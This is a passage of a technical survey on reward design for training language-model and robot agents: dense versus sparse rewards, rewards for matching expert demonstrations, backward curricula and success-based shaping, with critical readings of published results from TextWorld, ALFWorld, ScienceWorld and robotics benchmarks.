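Suppose TextWorld ran the apple task. In the quests it generates, each command has to make the next one possible, so the list would leave out closing the doors and have eight commands. The agent takes the apple from the fridge, wrongly carries it to the table and puts it down cold. The engine adds "take apple" and "go to fridge" to the front of the list. The agent follows the repaired list and wins. A fixed expert sequence of the same eight actions gives quite different scores along the way:

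| What the agent has just done | Commands left | TextWorld reward so far | Matched prefix | LCS length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taken the apple from the fridge | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Put the cold apple on the table | 7 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Picked it up and gone back to the fridge | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Heated the apple and delivered it | 0 | 8 | 3 | 8 |

The TextWorld column leaves out the reward for winning. The matched-prefix score does not rise again after the agent's mistake. The LCS score does, but it also rises during the mistake, because going to the table and putting the apple down are both actions the expert takes later. Only TextWorld's reward falls when the agent loses progress and rises again when the agent regains it.

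The total reward so far is always the list's original length minus its current length, so an agent gains nothing by repeatedly undoing and redoing a step. With γ = 1, this is potential-based shaping, except that the engine makes no correction when an attempt fails. An agent that runs out of time with three commands left keeps its reward of 5. Finishing still gives a higher reward, and a method like GRPO can learn from the difference between a failure that got far and one that didn't.

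The engine can't always repair the list. For example, no command can restore the apple once the agent has eaten it. The list also may not be the shortest one (in the example, the agent could have gone straight from the table to the microwave). The method also requires an engine that tracks the complete state of the game and has a solution from the start.

### Dense and sparse rewards in TextWorld

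Côté and colleagues report no experiment that compares this reward with the sparse one. The closest experiment is in Wang and Ammanabrolu's *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses a ready-made game where the player has to find the right food in a house and cook it. The designer can choose dense, balanced or sparse rewards, according to *A Simple Game*, a page of TextWorld's documentation. These settings may not use the winning list, so the experiment tests frequent rewards in general.

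Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 3,000 episodes at each setting and tested it on 100 new games. Each game takes about ten steps to solve, as the apple task does. RLOO is a policy-gradient method that compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others.

| Steps per reward | Wins with PPO | Wins with RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2 (sparse) | 41% | 35% |
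| 2.9 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.2 | 58% | 55% |

The untrained model had a win rate of 29%. The most frequent rewards raised it by 17 points with PPO (95% interval about 3 to 31) and 20 points with RLOO (about 6 to 34). With a reward about every three steps, PPO produced no improvement, while RLOO did as well as it did with the most frequent rewards. Wang and Ammanabrolu conclude that the designer has to match the reward's frequency to the algorithm. But each result seems to come from a single training run, so PPO's lack of improvement could also be due to one bad run.

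Completion rates fall as quests get longer. In other TextWorld games, where the agents appear to have received a reward only for winning, the same model completed 98% of four-command quests and 72% of eight-command quests after training with PPO. After training with GRPO, it completed 79% and 36%. The longer quests also had twice as many rooms and objects, so length isn't the only reason for the drop.

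Wang and Ammanabrolu also used TextWorld's expert solutions as training data, rather than to define a reward, in plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model. All the training games had four-command solutions.

| Demonstrations for SFT | Episodes of PPO | Four-command quests | Eight-command quests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 88% | 12% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 54% | 11% |
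| 60 | 400 | 85% | 59% |
| 100 | 0 | 95% | 55% |

The last three rows cost the same if one demonstration costs as much as ten episodes. Wang and Ammanabrolu recommend the mixture in the third row because it did best on the longer quests. But it won only four more of those in 100 than pure SFT did, and ten fewer of the short ones. The results are also inconsistent, since SFT on 80 demonstrations won only 29% of the longer quests, fewer than with 60 or 100. A safer reading is that a hundred solutions, used as ordinary training text, taught this model more than thousands of attempts with a reward at the end.

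Comparisons between dense and sparse rewards are easy to get wrong. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026), agents that call software tools scored 68% with a sparse reward and 54% with a dense one. But the sparse run used three times the learning rate, and the paper attributes 70% of the gap to that.

### Walkthroughs in interactive fiction

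Text adventures written for people, known as interactive fiction, are much harder than TextWorld's generated games. Fans publish walkthroughs for them, which list commands that win the game. Ammanabrolu and Riedl used these expert sequences to reward their agent, which got a bonus whenever it issued the walkthrough's command in the same state as in the walkthrough. Requiring the state to match rules out the empty matches that LCS allows. They kept each bonus below the smallest reward in the game itself, but many small bonuses can still add up to more than a single large game reward.

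Ammanabrolu and Riedl compared the walkthrough bonus with the sparse reward in *9:05*, a short game that a perfect player finishes in 25 commands. The agent needed 1,916 commands on average with the sparse reward and 1,267 with the bonus. When it had first learned to answer questions about other games, it needed 1,428 and 1,127. The bonus helped in both cases, but the agent still needed far more than 25 commands. Adding everything they could carry over from guides and other games reduced the average to 275.

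The walkthrough for the first chapter of *Anchorhead*, a horror game, has 39 commands. No agent learned to finish the chapter without a bonus for following the walkthrough, but the bonus alone wasn't enough. An agent trained only on this game got stuck at a total reward of about 7, while the best agent reached 41. It got stuck at a file cabinet, where the player has to type "look up Verlac", a name that hasn't come up in the game before. Agents with some preparation from guides or other games got past the cabinet and finished, although all but the best-prepared one spent a long time there first. This is an unusually clear example of a stall, because the agent never tried the command that would have earned the next reward. However, it comes from one game with three runs per method, and Ammanabrolu and Riedl weren't studying where agents stop.

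Work on *Zork*, the best-known game of this kind, has used expert play differently. *Comprehensible Context-driven Text Game Playing* (Yin and May, 2019) used a log of an expert winning all 350 points in 345 steps, but only to limit the agent to the 130 kinds of command that appear in it. The reward was the game's own score, minus 0.1 for every step and 1 for every command the game rejected. Even with a short list of commands, the score rarely changes. In one test with 21 commands, only 0.1% of the agent's steps earned a positive reward.

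In *Algorithmic Improvements for Deep Reinforcement Learning applied to Interactive Fiction*, Jain, Fedus and colleagues (2019) used a similar set of 131 commands in *Zork*. None of their agents got past 35 points, a tenth of the total, because of a troll the player has to kill. Yin and May list 13 commands for getting to the troll and killing it, and one mistake can spoil the attempt.

Jain and colleagues also built seven TextWorld games about making a salad, with a reward for each completed subtask, such as fetching lettuce and putting it on the kitchen counter. Their agent kept separate value estimates for each score it could reach, which is another way to put a progress index into the state. This helped on the easier levels, but all the agents did badly beyond the fourth level. These later levels have up to 295 possible commands, compared with 50 at level four, and subtask rewards don't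 help an agent that can't find the next reward.

Neither group rewarded an agent for following the walkthrough, so their results don't show whether such a reward would get an agent past the troll.

### Partial credit in ScienceWorld

*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a text game based on the elementary-school science curriculum. The agent works in a house with ten rooms, and its tasks include changing a substance's state of matter, growing a plant and mixing chemicals (*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, 2026). Wang and colleagues found that language models could easily state the conductivity of a known material but struggled to determine that of an unknown one by experiment. An agent with 1.5 million parameters that practised in the game for 100,000 steps did better than a model with 11 billion parameters that had learned only from text and expert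 demonstrations.

ScienceWorld's score runs from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit for subgoals. Papers usually report the average score, which is easy to mistake for a success rate. An agent that averages 0.64 completed at most 64% of its tasks and may have completed almost none. In ALFWorld, every attempt scores 1 or 0, so the average is the success rate.

In *From Novice to Expert*, Deng, Dou and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 without further training and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model after supervised fine-tuning. The two models' average scores in ScienceWorld were almost equal, at 53.6 and 54.5 out of 100, but in ALFWorld GPT-4 completed 36.6% of the tasks and the Llama model 67.8%. The games differ in many ways, so the ALFWorld gap doesn't prove that GPT-4 also finished fewer experiments in ScienceWorld. But the ScienceWorld averages don't rule it out, and the paper gives no completion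 rates for that game.

A partial score can mislead people reading test results, and if it is used for training, it can also mislead the agent. Deng and colleagues' PPO baseline used each game's final score as its reward, so it learned from partial credit in ScienceWorld and from all-or-nothing rewards in ALFWorld. It improved the Llama model by a negligible 0.5 points in ScienceWorld and 0.1 in ALFWorld. A proper test would train one agent on ScienceWorld's partial score and another on completion alone, then count the experiments each finished, but no such test seems to exist.

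Results are especially hard to interpret when the same partial score is used both to reward the model and to evaluate it. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a model to repair software, rewarding it either for passing every test or for the share of tests it passed. With the all-or-nothing reward, the model stayed at about 4%, where it had started. With the partial reward, it rose to 22%. They call these figures success rates but also state that they measure this task by the share of tests passed. Since 22% of the 25 test problems would be five and a half complete repairs, the figure is probably an average share. The model learned to pass a larger share of tests, but it is unclear whether it completed more repairs.

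### StepAgent and rewards for the expert's next action

StepAgent, a method by Deng and colleagues, is the best-documented attempt to reward language-model agents in text games for matching an expert's actions. They cut each demonstration after every action. At each cut, the model receives the expert's history so far, $h^*$, and chooses the next action, $a$. Training then compares $a$ with the expert's choice, $a^*$.

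One version of the method treats the two actions as a preferred and a rejected answer, and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^*\mid h^*)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^*\mid h^*)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid h^*)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid h^*)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, σ maps its input to between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the model reacts. The loss falls as the expert's action becomes more likely and the model's own action becomes less likely. If the model's output matches the expert's exactly, the two terms cancel and the model learns nothing from that example. The other version uses adversarial imitation learning, with the discriminator's output as the reward for PPO.

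As with the one-step prompts in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, an early mistake can't keep the model from seeing the later steps, but the model gets no practice recovering from its own mistakes. It also takes only one action from each history, so it can't loop or wait for more reward.

All the trained models in this table started from the same Llama model and the same supervised fine-tuning. ETO is an earlier method that also learns from the agent's failed attempts.

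| Training | ALFWorld, tasks completed | ScienceWorld, average score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 67.8% | 54.5 |
| SFT, then PPO on the final score | 67.9% | 55.0 |
| SFT, then ETO | 73.4% | 62.5 |
| SFT, then StepAgent with preferences | 75.5% | 63.6 |
| SFT, then StepAgent with a discriminator | 76.1% | 64.1 |

StepAgent came first in both environments, and did so again when Deng and colleagues repeated the comparison with a Mistral model. This consistency is encouraging, but the margins are small. ALFWorld's test set has 134 games, and StepAgent's lead there is about four games over ETO and eleven over SFT. The 95% interval for the lead over SFT is roughly −2 to +19 percentage points, calculated as if the two methods had been tested on separate games.

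More training eventually made StepAgent worse. In an online shopping task, the preference version peaked after three rounds and the discriminator version after seven. Deng and colleagues suggest that once the model acts much like the expert, the pairs of actions differ too little for it to learn from them.

They also tried to isolate the effect of the reward by training StepAgent on the final score alone. But the results they list for this version are identical to ETO's on all seven benchmarks, and the drops they quote in the text match the preference version of StepAgent. The figures therefore don't provide a controlled comparison between rewarding expert-like steps and rewarding success. Combining both rewards gave 76.2% in ALFWorld, essentially unchanged from 76.1%.

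Another way to score single steps is by what they lead to. *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (2024) estimates the value of each step by sampling how the game continues after it, then trains the model on pairs of better and worse actions. An unusual action that works can therefore score well, whereas StepAgent would push the model away from it. Deng and colleagues object that this sampling is slow because the agent has to play to the end each time.

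### ALFWorld agents trained on winning alone

When ALFWorld was new, its designers couldn't train an agent on the sparse reward. Agents built on pre-trained language models now do very well with that reward. *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model by several methods, without demonstrations or rewards for intermediate steps. Heating tasks are the same kind as the apple example, and "two objects" means finding two things and putting both in the same place.

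| Training method | All tasks | Heating | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| PPO | 82.8% | 95.0% | 75.0% |
| GRPO | 85.4% | 81.1% | 75.9% |
| GiGPO | 90.8% | 83.7% | 79.2% |
| HiPER | 97.4% | 96.3% | 95.5% |

The figures are averages over three runs. The heating column is the most surprising, because the untrained model completed no heating tasks, so a group of GRPO rollouts on one would at first have contained no success to learn from. The model presumably learned to find, carry and put down objects from the easier tasks, and then began to succeed at heating too. Training on a mixture of tasks can provide the early successes that designers otherwise try to get from partial rewards.

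The methods at the bottom of the table extract more information from the same final reward. GiGPO groups the moments when different rollouts were in the same state and compares what the agent did next. HiPER, proposed by Peng and colleagues, has the model write a subgoal, such as cleaning the cup, and decide at every turn whether to keep or change it. It then estimates separately how good each subgoal was and how well each command carried it out. These subgoals resemble the stages of a progress index, except that the model generates them and gets no reward for reaching them. HiPER passed a success rate of 80% in about 50 training steps, compared with about 140 for PPO and GRPO.

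Small numbers of demonstrations can still help an agent get started. Wang and Ammanabrolu's model completed no ALFWorld tasks at first. After SFT on 300 demonstrations, it completed about 47% in unfamiliar rooms, and PPO then raised this to 74% when the training games covered all six types of task. Kruengkrai and Yoshino used only 42 demonstrations to start a much smaller model, which then learned from its own successes over 4,000 attempts. They gave no credit to any action that got the reply "Nothing happens", even in a successful attempt. The agent therefore learns fewer useless actions, and the method needs only the game's error message, not an expert to compare against.

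HiPER scored 97.4% and StepAgent 76.1%, but they used different base models, prompts and amounts of training, so the gap is not clear evidence for training on success. With such differences, the gain from PPO on the final reward was 0.1 points in Deng and colleagues' experiment and almost 69 in Peng and colleagues'. The PPO baseline that StepAgent beat was probably undertrained, so StepAgent's advantage over task-success rewards may not be real. However, nobody seems to have tried StepAgent's reward with the newer models and longer training that Peng and colleagues used. Xu and colleagues beat GRPO in ALFWorld using the expert's advantage, but this rewards progress towards the goal rather than acting like the expert. A fair test would start from one model, give it the same number of attempts under each reward, and count the games it wins, but there still seems to be no such test of expert-matching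 rewards in ALFWorld.

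## Training methods that carry agents to the end of the task

An agent that gets each action right with probability 0.7 completes the apple task in 2.8% of rollouts. If its training rollouts start after the expert's eighth action, with the apple hot and the microwave shut, only two actions remain and 49% of the rollouts succeed. A GRPO group of eight such rollouts contains both successes and failures more than 99% of the time, compared with about 20% when the rollouts start from the beginning. The sparse reward then provides plenty of signal for the late steps without a match score.

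### Starting near the end

In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), Tim Salimans and Richard Chen start each training episode from a saved state in a human player's game, at first near the end. The agent tries to score at least as many points as the human did from there. Once it succeeds in 20% of attempts, they move the starting point back a little, repeating this until the agent plays from the beginning. The trained agent scored 74,500 points, more than any published agent at the time.

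This backward curriculum works because each move back adds little that is new. Suppose the agent starts with a 0.5 chance of getting each action right. It needs about a thousand attempts on average to succeed for the first time from the beginning of the apple task. If it has already mastered the later actions, moving the starting point back by one action adds only one unfamiliar choice, and it needs about two attempts on average to succeed. Ten such stages take far fewer attempts in total than starting from the beginning.

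The method takes starting states from the demonstration but does not reward the agent for copying it. An agent that starts with the hot apple in an open microwave can leave the door open and still earn the full reward, so the method avoids the main flaw of prefix scores. It needs an environment that can return to a chosen state. A text game can do this by repeating the expert's commands, and most simulators can load a saved state, but a real kitchen is harder to reset.

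It can also be slow because the agent has to play longer and longer episodes as the starting point moves back, as *Divide & Conquer Imitation Learning* (Chenu, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2022) points out. Agents trained this way also often forget what they learned earlier, according to *Leveraging Sequentiality in Reinforcement Learning from a Single Demonstration* (Chenu, Serris and colleagues, 2022).

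### Working backwards, then outwards

A backward curriculum from one demonstration teaches the agent to succeed from one starting position, so the agent may fail if the apple is on a different shelf. Reverse-forward curricula add a second phase, in which the agent practises from many ordinary starting positions.

*FlashRFCL* (Choi, Tao and Christensen, 2026) describes a fast version for simulated robots. In the reverse phase, the starting point moves back four time steps whenever the agent has succeeded in its last ten episodes from the current point. In the forward phase, the agent draws from 1,024 starting positions. It practises most often from those where it sometimes succeeds, less often from those where it has never succeeded, and least often from those where it succeeds 75% of the time or more. Half of these positions are sampled with a bias towards the demonstration's own starting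 position, so that the agent doesn't suddenly face problems it can't solve.

FlashRFCL begins the forward phase as soon as the agent has worked back through one demonstration. An earlier version waited until the agent had worked back through all of them, so one difficult demonstration could delay all of training.

With a sparse reward and one demonstration per task, FlashRFCL reached a success rate of nearly 100% across 14 tasks within an hour, which none of the three other methods tested did. The tasks included inserting a peg into a hole and having a humanoid put an apple in a bowl. Removing the expert's actions and keeping only the states made little difference, so the designer doesn't need to know which motor commands the expert used.

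When Choi and colleagues replaced their learning algorithm with PPO, the agents failed completely. PPO discards its data after each update, while the algorithms that worked keep learning from old episodes. Salimans and Chen used PPO successfully, so the failure doesn't extend to all curricula, but it is a warning for language-model agents, which mostly learn with PPO or GRPO.

### Replaying the expert's opening

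The obvious way to start a language-model agent partway through a text game is to replay some of the expert's commands and let the agent continue. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *From Trajectories to Prefixes*, tested this with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and demonstrations from a much larger one. They cut each demonstration at up to three points, where a supervised model's uncertainty about the next word changed most sharply. They replayed the commands before each cut and checked that the game reached the recorded situation. The agent played on from there and received the sparse reward.

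The full method, Prefix-GRPO, also trains the model to produce the expert's opening. The size of this update depends on how far the agent's continuation scored from its group's average, but the update always pushes the model towards the expert's opening, even when the continuation did badly. In effect, the method combines imitation of the opening with reinforcement learning on the rest.

The ALFWorld results below come from 200 games, each attempted eight times. The last column is the share of games that the agent won at least once.

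| Training | All attempts | Heating | Two objects | Won at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 13.0% | 6.4% | 53.0% |
| SFT only | 38.6% | 16.5% | 25.0% | 75.5% |
| GRPO from the start of the game | 63.6% | 61.2% | 37.5% | 87.3% |
| Replayed openings, without imitation | 52.6% | 52.5% | 23.6% | 80.0% |
| Prefix-GRPO | 70.3% | 70.5% | 44.2% | 94.5% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 74.3% | 67.5% | 51.9% | 90.5% |
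| SFT, then a GRPO variant | 76.5% | 60.0% | 61.1% | 93.5% |

Replaying openings without imitating them worked worse than always starting at the beginning. Each demonstration supplied up to three prompts with an opening and only one without, so the agent probably got too little practice at the early steps, which it had to perform itself in the test. Salimans and Chen's method and FlashRFCL both eventually return the agent to the true start, but this version of prefix replay has no schedule for doing so.

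Imitating the opening raised the success rate by almost 18 points, but SFT followed by ordinary GRPO is simpler and did better. Prefix-GRPO needs a supervised model too, to choose the cuts and calculate its updates. In TextCraft, a game about crafting items from recipes, SFT alone averaged 83.9% and Prefix-GRPO 81.6%. Prefix-GRPO has a slight lead in games won at least once, but its lead over the best alternative in ALFWorld is two games in 200, and most of the results come from single training runs. Its clearest advantage is on heating tasks, where it is only three points ahead of SFT followed by GRPO.

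### One step at a time

Step-wise training on expert histories puts the agent at every point in the demonstration without running the environment. To score how closely the agent's next action resembles the expert's, Deng and colleagues look for matching stretches of text. If these contain M characters in total, and the two actions have lengths $|S_1|$ and $|S_2|$, the reward is

$$R = \frac{2M}{|S_1| + |S_2|}$$

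or −1 if the answer has the wrong format. The tenth action gets as many prompts as the first, which removes the imbalance that makes an agent under a prefix score learn its early steps first.

The most useful comparison is on competition mathematics, where Deng and colleagues trained the same seven-billion-parameter model on the same thousand problems in several ways:

| Training | Average score |
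|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| Reward for a correct final answer | 24.5 |
| Reward for resembling the whole expert solution | 25.9 |
| Backward curriculum with a final-answer reward | 26.6 |
| Step-wise reward | 27.6 |
| Step-wise reward, then final-answer reward | 28.3 |

Splitting the solution into steps seems to help, but the differences are small. Deng and colleagues report an average of 27.6 for the step-wise reward, but the seven scores behind it average 26.9, so one of the published figures is probably a misprint. If 26.9 is correct, the step-wise reward is only 0.3 points ahead of the backward curriculum. Much of the step-wise method's gain depends on discarding groups of rollouts whose rewards are nearly equal. Without that filter, it scored 24.7, about the same as the untrained model.

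The results for software repair look better. When told which files to edit, the model trained with step-wise rewards fixed 14.8% of problems, compared with 5.8% for the starting model and 8.4% for a model that another group trained by SFT. When it also had to find the right files, it fixed 8.6%, compared with 3.2% for the starting model and 4.2% for the SFT model. But the SFT model learned from different demonstrations, which may explain some of its gap with the step-wise model.

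The agent still never practises recovering from its own errors. *SOLAR-RL* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in agents that learn to operate phones by imitation. A slightly unfamiliar screen leads to a mistake, which leads to a less familiar screen, and the agent cannot recover.

One remedy is to put errors into the demonstrations. He, Ding and colleagues (*DeepTool*, 2026) train models to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code. While generating the expert solutions, they sometimes corrupt the code so that it fails, or leave the code alone and return a false error message such as a timeout. The expert model then has to respond to the error, and its recovery becomes part of the history. They interfere with 10% of code steps in the data for supervised training and 20% in the data for step-wise reinforcement learning.

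Adding the reinforcement-learning stage improved a seven-billion-parameter model on six of seven tests. Its score on one set of standard problems rose from 70.4 to 84.7, but on the one test where it did worse, its score fell from 68.1 to 64.0. Both stages used data with injected errors, so these gains measure the effect of the extra training, not of the errors. Random errors may also differ from the mistakes an agent tends to make. Training on those mistakes requires the agent's own attempts, and RoboAgent's second training stage used corrected versions of such attempts.

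### Connecting one stage to the next

Another way to shorten the problem is to cut the demonstration into stages and teach each one separately. However, an agent can complete one stage in a way that prevents it from completing the next. For example, a robot whose first stage is to carry an apple to the microwave might complete that stage but stop too close to open the door.

The algorithm in *Divide & Conquer Imitation Learning*, called DCIL, handles this with a chaining bonus. Chenu and colleagues divide the demonstration into segments of equal length and use the end of each segment as a goal, described by a few numbers such as the position of the robot's hand. Each episode starts from a demonstrated state at the beginning of a segment, more often one the agent tends to fail. If the agent reaches goal $g_i$ in state s, it gets

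$$1 + V(s, g_{i+1})$$

where V is its current estimate of the reward it can expect on the way to the next goal. If stopping at arm's length from the microwave makes opening the door certain, and stopping too close makes it impossible, the two ways of finishing the first stage are worth about 2 and 1. The agent then has a reason to stop in the right place.

After completing a stage, the agent immediately tries the next one from wherever it ended up. Chenu and colleagues call this overshoot. The agent thus practices from the positions it reaches itself, which may differ from the expert's.

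They tested both parts on a simulated car in a maze. The car can't turn on the spot, so reaching a corner while facing the wall is useless. The goals specify a position but not a direction, which makes this mistake easy. Agents with the chaining bonus did much better than agents without it, and only the full method solved the maze in all 30 runs, taking at most 100,000 steps. Backplay, another version of the backward curriculum, hadn't solved the maze after a million steps.

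DCIL also learned to put an object on a shelf with a simulated robot arm, about a thousand times faster than Backplay. That figure is less reliable because Chenu and colleagues took Backplay's result from an earlier paper and couldn't reproduce it with the original code. They also left out the roughly 10% of their own runs in which the learned values diverged.

A successor, DCIL-II, builds the connection into the task itself. It adds the number of the current goal to the state and doesn't treat intermediate goals as endings, so the ordinary value estimate after reaching a goal becomes

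$$1 + \gamma V(s', i+1)$$

where s′ is the state the agent has reached. The reward for later stages then flows back to earlier ones without a separate bonus. Chenu and colleagues used it to teach a simulated humanoid to walk and to stand up, each from a single demonstration.

Neither version needs the expert's actions, but both need resets to selected states and a designer who can choose the few numbers that describe a goal. Both also reward the agent for the number of stages it completes, with no extra reward for finishing the task. The agent could therefore still favour a route that reliably completes most stages over one that skips some stages but always finishes.

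### Raising the discount factor

When an agent copies a video, it can earn reward for the late frames without doing the early steps, like the robot arm that went straight for the bottle without picking up the stick. In *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling*, Yuyang Liu and colleagues (2024) give distant rewards little weight at first, so that the agent doesn't skip the early steps to pursue them.

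Their method repeatedly measures how far the agent can follow the demonstration. It matches each frame of the agent's video to the most similar expert frame and looks for the longest run of matches that moves forward through the demonstration, with gaps allowed. If this shows that the agent can follow the first k steps, the discount factor becomes

$$\gamma = \alpha^{1/k}$$

where α is a constant between 0 and 1. A reward k steps away then always counts for α. With α = 0.2, for example, γ is 0.72 when the agent can follow five steps and 0.97 when it can follow fifty. At γ = 0.72, a reward ten steps away counts for only 0.04, so the agent gains little by hurrying past the stick to push the bottle.

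Koprulu and colleagues also raised the discount factor during training, but gradually over time, whereas this schedule raises it only as the agent makes progress. It did better than existing methods on all nine Meta-World tasks tested, including some that those methods couldn't learn. It needs neither resets nor action labels, but it depends on recognising progress in images, which would be difficult for a step like heating an apple.

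When the discount factor is low, a reward at the end of a long task has little effect on the agent. A schedule that starts with a low discount factor therefore suits dense rewards better than sparse ones, and the factor has to become high before the agent can give finishing the task proper weight.

### Fading out the bonus

If a match score remains part of the reward, the agent may end up serving it instead of the task. The simplest repair is to reduce its weight during training:

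$$r = r_{\mathrm{task}} + \beta_t\, m$$

Here m is the match score and $\beta_t$ falls to 0. Trapit Bansal and colleagues used a similar scheme in 2017 for simulated wrestlers and footballers. A reward for basic movement dominated at first, then fell linearly as a reward for winning replaced it.

If actions carry a penalty, removing the bonus too early can make the agent stop trying. Suppose each action in the apple task has a penalty of 0.02, the first nine always work and the last works 5% of the time. With a bonus of 0.1 per matched action, attempting the last action is worth 0.035 on average, so the agent keeps practising it. If the bonus disappears now, the full plan brings 0.2 in penalties and an average reward of 0.05, so the agent does best by doing nothing. It has to finish more than 20% of the time before the designer can safely remove the bonus. Fading the bonus as the success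 rate rises therefore makes more sense than following a fixed timetable.

In GRPO, fading has an odd effect because the method divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. If all eight rollouts fail, only the match score varies, and shrinking it by a factor of ten changes almost nothing. The bonus keeps its full influence on these groups until its weight is exactly 0. Where some rollouts succeed, a smaller weight does make a difference. Take the earlier group in which one plan copies the expert, six stop a step short and one leaves the fridge open but delivers the apple, scored with the quadratic prefix score. The advantages are:

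| Rollouts | Prefix score only | Completion + prefix score | Completion + 0.1 × prefix score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full copy | +1.0 | +2.6 | +1.8 |
| Six that stop after nine actions | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| One that leaves the fridge open | −2.6 | +0.3 | +1.6 |

A small constant bonus may therefore be enough for GRPO. It separates better failures from worse ones when every plan in the group fails, and has little effect once one succeeds. The drawback is that training requires running every plan to find out whether it works.

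### Learning from a second agent

In *Action Guidance* (2020), Shengyi Huang and Santiago Ontañón train a main agent on the sparse reward alone and separate auxiliary agents on shaped rewards. Early in training, the auxiliary agents choose many of the actions, and the main agent learns from the results. The auxiliary agents' share of the actions then falls until the main agent acts mostly by itself.

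The main agent is learning from actions it didn't choose, so its updates need a correction. They multiply each action's contribution by

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{main}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{aux}}(a \mid s)}$$

If the auxiliary agent chooses "go to microwave" with probability 0.9 and the main agent would choose it with probability 0.1, the action counts about a ninth as much as one the main agent chose itself. The main agent therefore gets less guidance the more the two agents differ, even though that is when it needs guidance most.

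In μRTS, a simplified strategy game, the main agent learned almost as quickly as an agent with a shaped reward, and it ended up pursuing the true objective. The method needs no resets, but it requires training more than one agent, and the auxiliary agents must occasionally finish the task. If the auxiliary agent in the apple task always stops after nine actions, the main agent gets nine useful actions to learn from but no reward for any of them.

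### Rewarding progress and completion together

SOLAR-RL trains phone-operating agents on recorded demonstrations, without running a phone. At each recorded screen, the model proposes eight actions. The method links the first proposal at every screen into one artificial rollout, the second into another, and so on. It cuts off each rollout at the first action that differs too much from the expert's. The reward for a rollout is

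$$R = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t s_t + \frac{T}{N} + \mathbf{1}[\text{success}]$$

where T is the rollout's length, N is the expert's and $s_t$, between 0 and 1, says how closely action t agrees with the expert's. In a ten-action task, a perfect rollout earns 3. One that goes wrong at the last action earns 1.9. Under a linear prefix score these two would earn 1 and 0.9, so the completion term makes the final action worth eleven times as much.

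The method then spreads the reward over individual steps. Only good actions before the first failure receive positive reward, and the failing action receives a penalty. This helps the learner find where the rollout went wrong.

Zhou and colleagues compared SOLAR-RL with GRPO with a sparse reward, using the same starting model and training budget, and measured the share of individual steps that were correct. On tasks of 14 or more steps that called for multi-step reasoning, SOLAR-RL peaked at about 66%, while GRPO levelled off at 58–60%. On tasks of 6 to 13 steps, the figures were about 70% and 66–67%. Completing a task is much harder than getting most steps right. If errors were independent, an agent that got 66% of steps right would complete a 14-step task about once in 300 attempts. In AndroidWorld, where agents operate real apps, SOLAR-RL completed 33.7% of tasks. The systems it was compared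 with there came from different groups and used different data, so the comparison doesn't show how much SOLAR-RL's reward contributed.

The completion term also only partly measures whether the agent finishes the task. Because training doesn't run a phone, the method can judge success only by comparing the model's actions with the expert's recorded ones, so it counts a different but equally good route as a failure. As in step-wise training, the model is shown only the expert's screens, never the results of its own mistakes.

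### Matching the agent's own successes

Success visitation matching replaces the expert with the agent's own successful episodes. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, sort past episodes into successes and failures and reward the agent for doing what is more common among the successes:

$$r(s,a) = r_{\mathrm{task}}(s) + \lambda\, \mathrm{clip}_\beta\!\left(\log\frac{w^+(s,a)}{w^-(s,a)}\right)$$

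Here $w^+$ and $w^-$ are the shares of successful and failed episodes that contain action a in state s at that time step. The clip keeps the logarithm between −β and β, and λ sets the size of the bonus. A state-action pair that appears in no successful episode gets −β. In practice, a classifier learns to distinguish successful episodes from failed ones, and its output D gives the ratio as D/(1 − D). Jena and colleagues recommend this form for adversarial imitation. The main difference from that method is that the set of good examples grows whenever the agent succeeds.

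Tsao and colleagues prove that if actions have fixed effects, any policy that maximises this reward also maximises the sparse one. From the last step that a failed rollout shares with any recorded success, the agent could have repeated the rest of that success, because nothing is random. Every later step of the failed rollout earns the minimum, so repeating the success would have earned at least as much at each step, plus the task reward. If the failed rollout shares no step with any success, it earns the minimum throughout, and any completed rollout earns more.

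When outcomes are random, a recorded success may have been luck. In the earlier example, the agent drops the slippery apple in the fridge four times out of five but never drops the one on the counter. If every past episode used the fridge apple, its steps are equally common in successes and failures, so they earn no bonus or penalty, and the expected return is 0.2. The counter apple appears in no recorded success, so each step towards it earns −λβ. If that penalty is 0.1 and the route takes ten steps, the certain success is worth 1 − 1 = 0. An agent maximizing return would therefore keep choosing the fridge apple. A learned classifier may penalize unfamiliar states less than this exact count does, but this isn't guaranteed.

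Tsao and colleagues tested the method by further training robot policies that had already learned by imitation. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, the new reward led to faster learning or a higher final success rate than the sparse reward and several other shaped rewards. In a second simulator, it raised success to about 90% on three tasks where the other methods brought no improvement. On a real robot, where repeating an action doesn't produce exactly the same effect, success exceeded 80% on all three tasks, two of which the robot failed to learn from the sparse reward. With a large pre-trained model, the method needed about half as many steps as the sparse reward to reach 90% success.

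It needs no resets or expert during training, but it needs some successes to start with. When Tsao and colleagues instead trained agents from scratch with 200 demonstrations, the method clearly beat the sparse reward but did no better than GAIL, a standard form of adversarial imitation. They suggest the two rewards are nearly the same in that case. At first the agent has no successes of its own, so both methods compare the expert's episodes with the agent's failures.
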